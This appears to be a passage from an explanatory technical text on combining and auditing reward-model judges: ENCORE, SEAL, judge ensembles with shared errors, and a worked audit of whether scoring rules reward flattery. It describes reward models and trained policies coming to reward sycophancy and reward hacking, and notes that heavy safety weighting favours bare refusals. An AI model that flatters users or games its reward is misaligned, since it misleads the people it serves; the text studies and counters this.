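Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose a way to set such weights without training. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers against ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which measures how widely the ratings are spread:

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>*(*z*) is the share of answers that received rating *z* under rule *k*. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people's choices, with a correlation of −0.93. Li and colleagues suggest that widely spread ratings resemble random guessing. ENCORE therefore gives those rules less weight:

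$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The setting τ, normally 2, controls how strongly entropy matters. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs for the same heads with different weights.

| Weights | All safety pairs | Do Not Answer (requests to refuse) | Harmless requests that sound alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Learned by a network like ArmoRM's | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
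| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Most of ENCORE's advantage over equal weights comes from one set of 136 pairs, Do Not Answer, where it got about 17 more right. With a different base model, ENCORE beat equal weights by 5.4 points, but random weights also beat them, by 2.9 points.

ENCORE tends to give extra weight to traits that are rare but important. A rule that one answer in 100 breaks has an entropy of about 0.06, while a rule with ratings spread evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. With one rarely broken rule and nine evenly spread ones, the rarely broken rule gets a weight of 0.19 instead of the 0.10 it would get under equal weights. That may still be too little, because an answer that loses a full point for breaking this rule can make up the loss by scoring 0.24 points higher on each of the other nine.

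Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule is useful, either. A rule that no answer breaks has an entropy of zero, so it would get the largest weight even though it doesn't help distinguish between answers. Flattery, by contrast, is a matter of degree, so its ratings would probably be spread out, and ENCORE would reduce their weight even if they were accurate.

Rare traits are more at risk when the weights are learned from preference pairs. If all the weights start at zero, the first push on a rule's weight is half the average amount by which preferred answers outscore rejected ones on that rule. A rule that applies to one pair in 100, and scores the preferred answer a full point higher each time, gets a push of 0.005. A rule that separates every pair by 0.2 points, but scores the preferred answer higher only 70% of the time, gets a push of 0.04. The less reliable rule therefore gets eight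 times the push at first, though long training would eventually favour the reliable one.

All of this treats people's choices as correct. If people tend to choose flattering answers, a rule that correctly penalises flattery will look inaccurate, and its learned weight will shrink toward zero.

### SEAL: working backwards from the scores

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, start from a judge's scores and estimate which features earn them. The method has four steps:

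1. List the features that training should reward, called targets, and others that it might reward by accident, called spoilers.
2. Have a language model mark which features each answer in the preference data has.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. Run a regression that predicts the scores from the features.

The regression is

$$r_i = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

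where *t<sub>i</sub>*(τ) is 1 if answer *i* has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, α<sub>i</sub> adjusts for the prompt, and ε<sub>i</sub> is whatever the features don't explain. The coefficient β<sub>τ</sub> estimates how many points the feature earns when the other listed features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Their targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and their 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive tone. They studied a small public reward model before and after it trained on those pairs. Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterward, so the training taught the model to reward harmlessness. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, but was still more than a third as large as that of harmlessness.

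After training, the reward model disagreed with people on 26% of the pairs, including 8% that it had ranked correctly before training. Some of these pairs may be mislabeled. The language model that marked the features agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times. But the two models could also be making the same mistakes.

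A regression can't show that a feature causes a higher score, so Revel and colleagues also rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone while trying to keep the meaning. Agreement with people fell by three points. Among the features they checked, only positive tone had a clear effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new error rose by 12% or 13%. This matters because a frank review of a bad business plan is usually less positive than a flattering one.

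SEAL is easy to extend to two judges that score the same answers. If the total score is *h* + *ws*, each feature's coefficient for the total is its helpfulness coefficient plus *w* times its safety coefficient.

The main limitation is that the regression covers only the features on its list. If flattery isn't listed, the regression may credit the points it earns to positive tone or eloquence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find unlisted features. It looks for pairs where the reward model prefers a different answer than people do, proposes explanations, and keeps those that hold up when the answers are edited in both directions. Because the search starts from these disagreements, it would skip a pair where people also preferred the flattering reply.

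### When several judges agree on a mistake

A developer can also train several judges to score the same quality and treat disagreement among them as a warning, which doesn't require naming the trait. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the spread of an ensemble's estimates this way, but its tests involve grid worlds and simulated control tasks, not language models. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares its own method with one that uses the lowest score from several heads.

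In a boundary conflict, both judges can be right. If five helpfulness judges disagree about helpfulness, at least one of them must be wrong.

The trouble is that they can also be wrong together. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u* of its own. If the parts are independent and there are *J* judges, then

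$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between a judge's score and the group's mean. The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula, and adding judges doesn't reduce it in the first. The table compares judges with mostly individual errors (a variance of 0.25 for *u* and 0.04 for *c*) and judges with mostly shared errors (the reverse):

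| Errors | Error variance, 5 judges | Disagreement, 5 judges | Error variance, 19 judges | Disagreement, 19 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly individual | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Mostly shared | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The judges with mostly shared errors look much more trustworthy because they agree, but their average is worse.

Judges trained on the same labels would often share errors. If most annotators chose the flattering reply, five judges that learned those labels well would all score it higher, whatever random seed they started from. Their scores alone would not reveal the mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a verified answer or a label from someone who checked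 the facts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that a policy trained on a growing ensemble with a shared bias ends up optimised for the biased average.

Judges from different developers also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine chat models from seven families to decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

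$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1) \times 0.391}$$

The nine judges together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, 19 judges would be equivalent to about 2.4, and adding more could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they agreed unanimously they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. People had disagreed substantially on a third of the items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. But Kohli also found the equivalent of only about two independent votes on RewardBench pairs.

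Ensembles still help a little. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the five models' scores increased the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one model. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement between models did no better than a plain average. The average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

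### A worked audit of flattery

A developer can test directly whether a pair of judges and their combination rule together reward a known trait, such as flattery about bad business plans.

The first step is to collect hopeless plans and write two replies to each. The replies make the same suggestions and are about the same length, but one says the plan will probably lose money and the other calls it brilliant. The plans all need to be hopeless because praise for a good plan isn't flattery.

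It is difficult to change one trait of an answer without changing others. For example, a flattering rewrite may also be more fluent. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers and describes the results as only approximate. The developer can rewrite half the pairs from frank to flattering and the other half from flattering to frank, so that any polish added by rewriting roughly cancels out. Some traits can be tested without rewriting the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed the race or gender mentioned in the prompt and kept the answer identical. The reward model it tested systematically gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt said "white" or "male".

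Next, both judges score every reply. Say that the frank replies average 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.90 for safety, and the flattering ones 0.80 and 0.85. The safety judge does penalise flattery, but only slightly. The developer then applies the combination rule to each reply and subtracts:

$$\Delta = f(h_{\text{flattering}}, s_{\text{flattering}}) - f(h_{\text{frank}}, s_{\text{frank}})$$

If Δ is positive, training rewards flattery. For replies with exactly these average scores, the results are:

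| Combination rule | Frank | Flattering | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, safety weight 1 | 1.50 | 1.65 | +0.15 |
| Sum, safety weight 6 | 6.00 | 5.90 | −0.10 |
| Llama 2's switch, untagged prompt | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Llama 2's switch, tagged prompt | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.68 | +0.14 |

A safety weight of 6 reverses the sign, but it would also make the bare refusal score higher than the safe overview in the earlier example about door locks. Tagging every business plan as risky would also work, but the policy would then receive no reward for being helpful. It would be better to add labels that teach the helpfulness judge to prefer the frank reply.

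The sign of the average Δ is unreliable when there are few pairs. If Δ averages 0.15 and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.35 with two pairs and 0.05 with 100, so only the larger sample could rule out chance. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ran tests like this on ArmoRM and found that it rewarded confidence and strongly penalised sycophancy, which would help the user with the business plan. But each result comes from only two pairs, and Nadaf recommends much larger sets.

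*DynaCF* (2026) removes surface features such as tone or formatting from a winning reply and checks whether it still beats the same competing reply. Removing flattery in the same way would show how often praise alone decides which reply wins. The developer should also look at the highest-scoring flattering replies, because an average can hide the cases that matter most.

If the audit finds a problem, the reward model can be edited instead of retrained. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the model's final layer, reducing the weight it gives to an internal direction that tracks a trait such as length, confidence or sycophancy. On pairs where style conflicted with people's preference, one reward model's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Policies trained with the edited rewards were also less sycophantic, with similar overall quality. The method selects which traits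 to correct for each new dataset, but only from a list written in advance.
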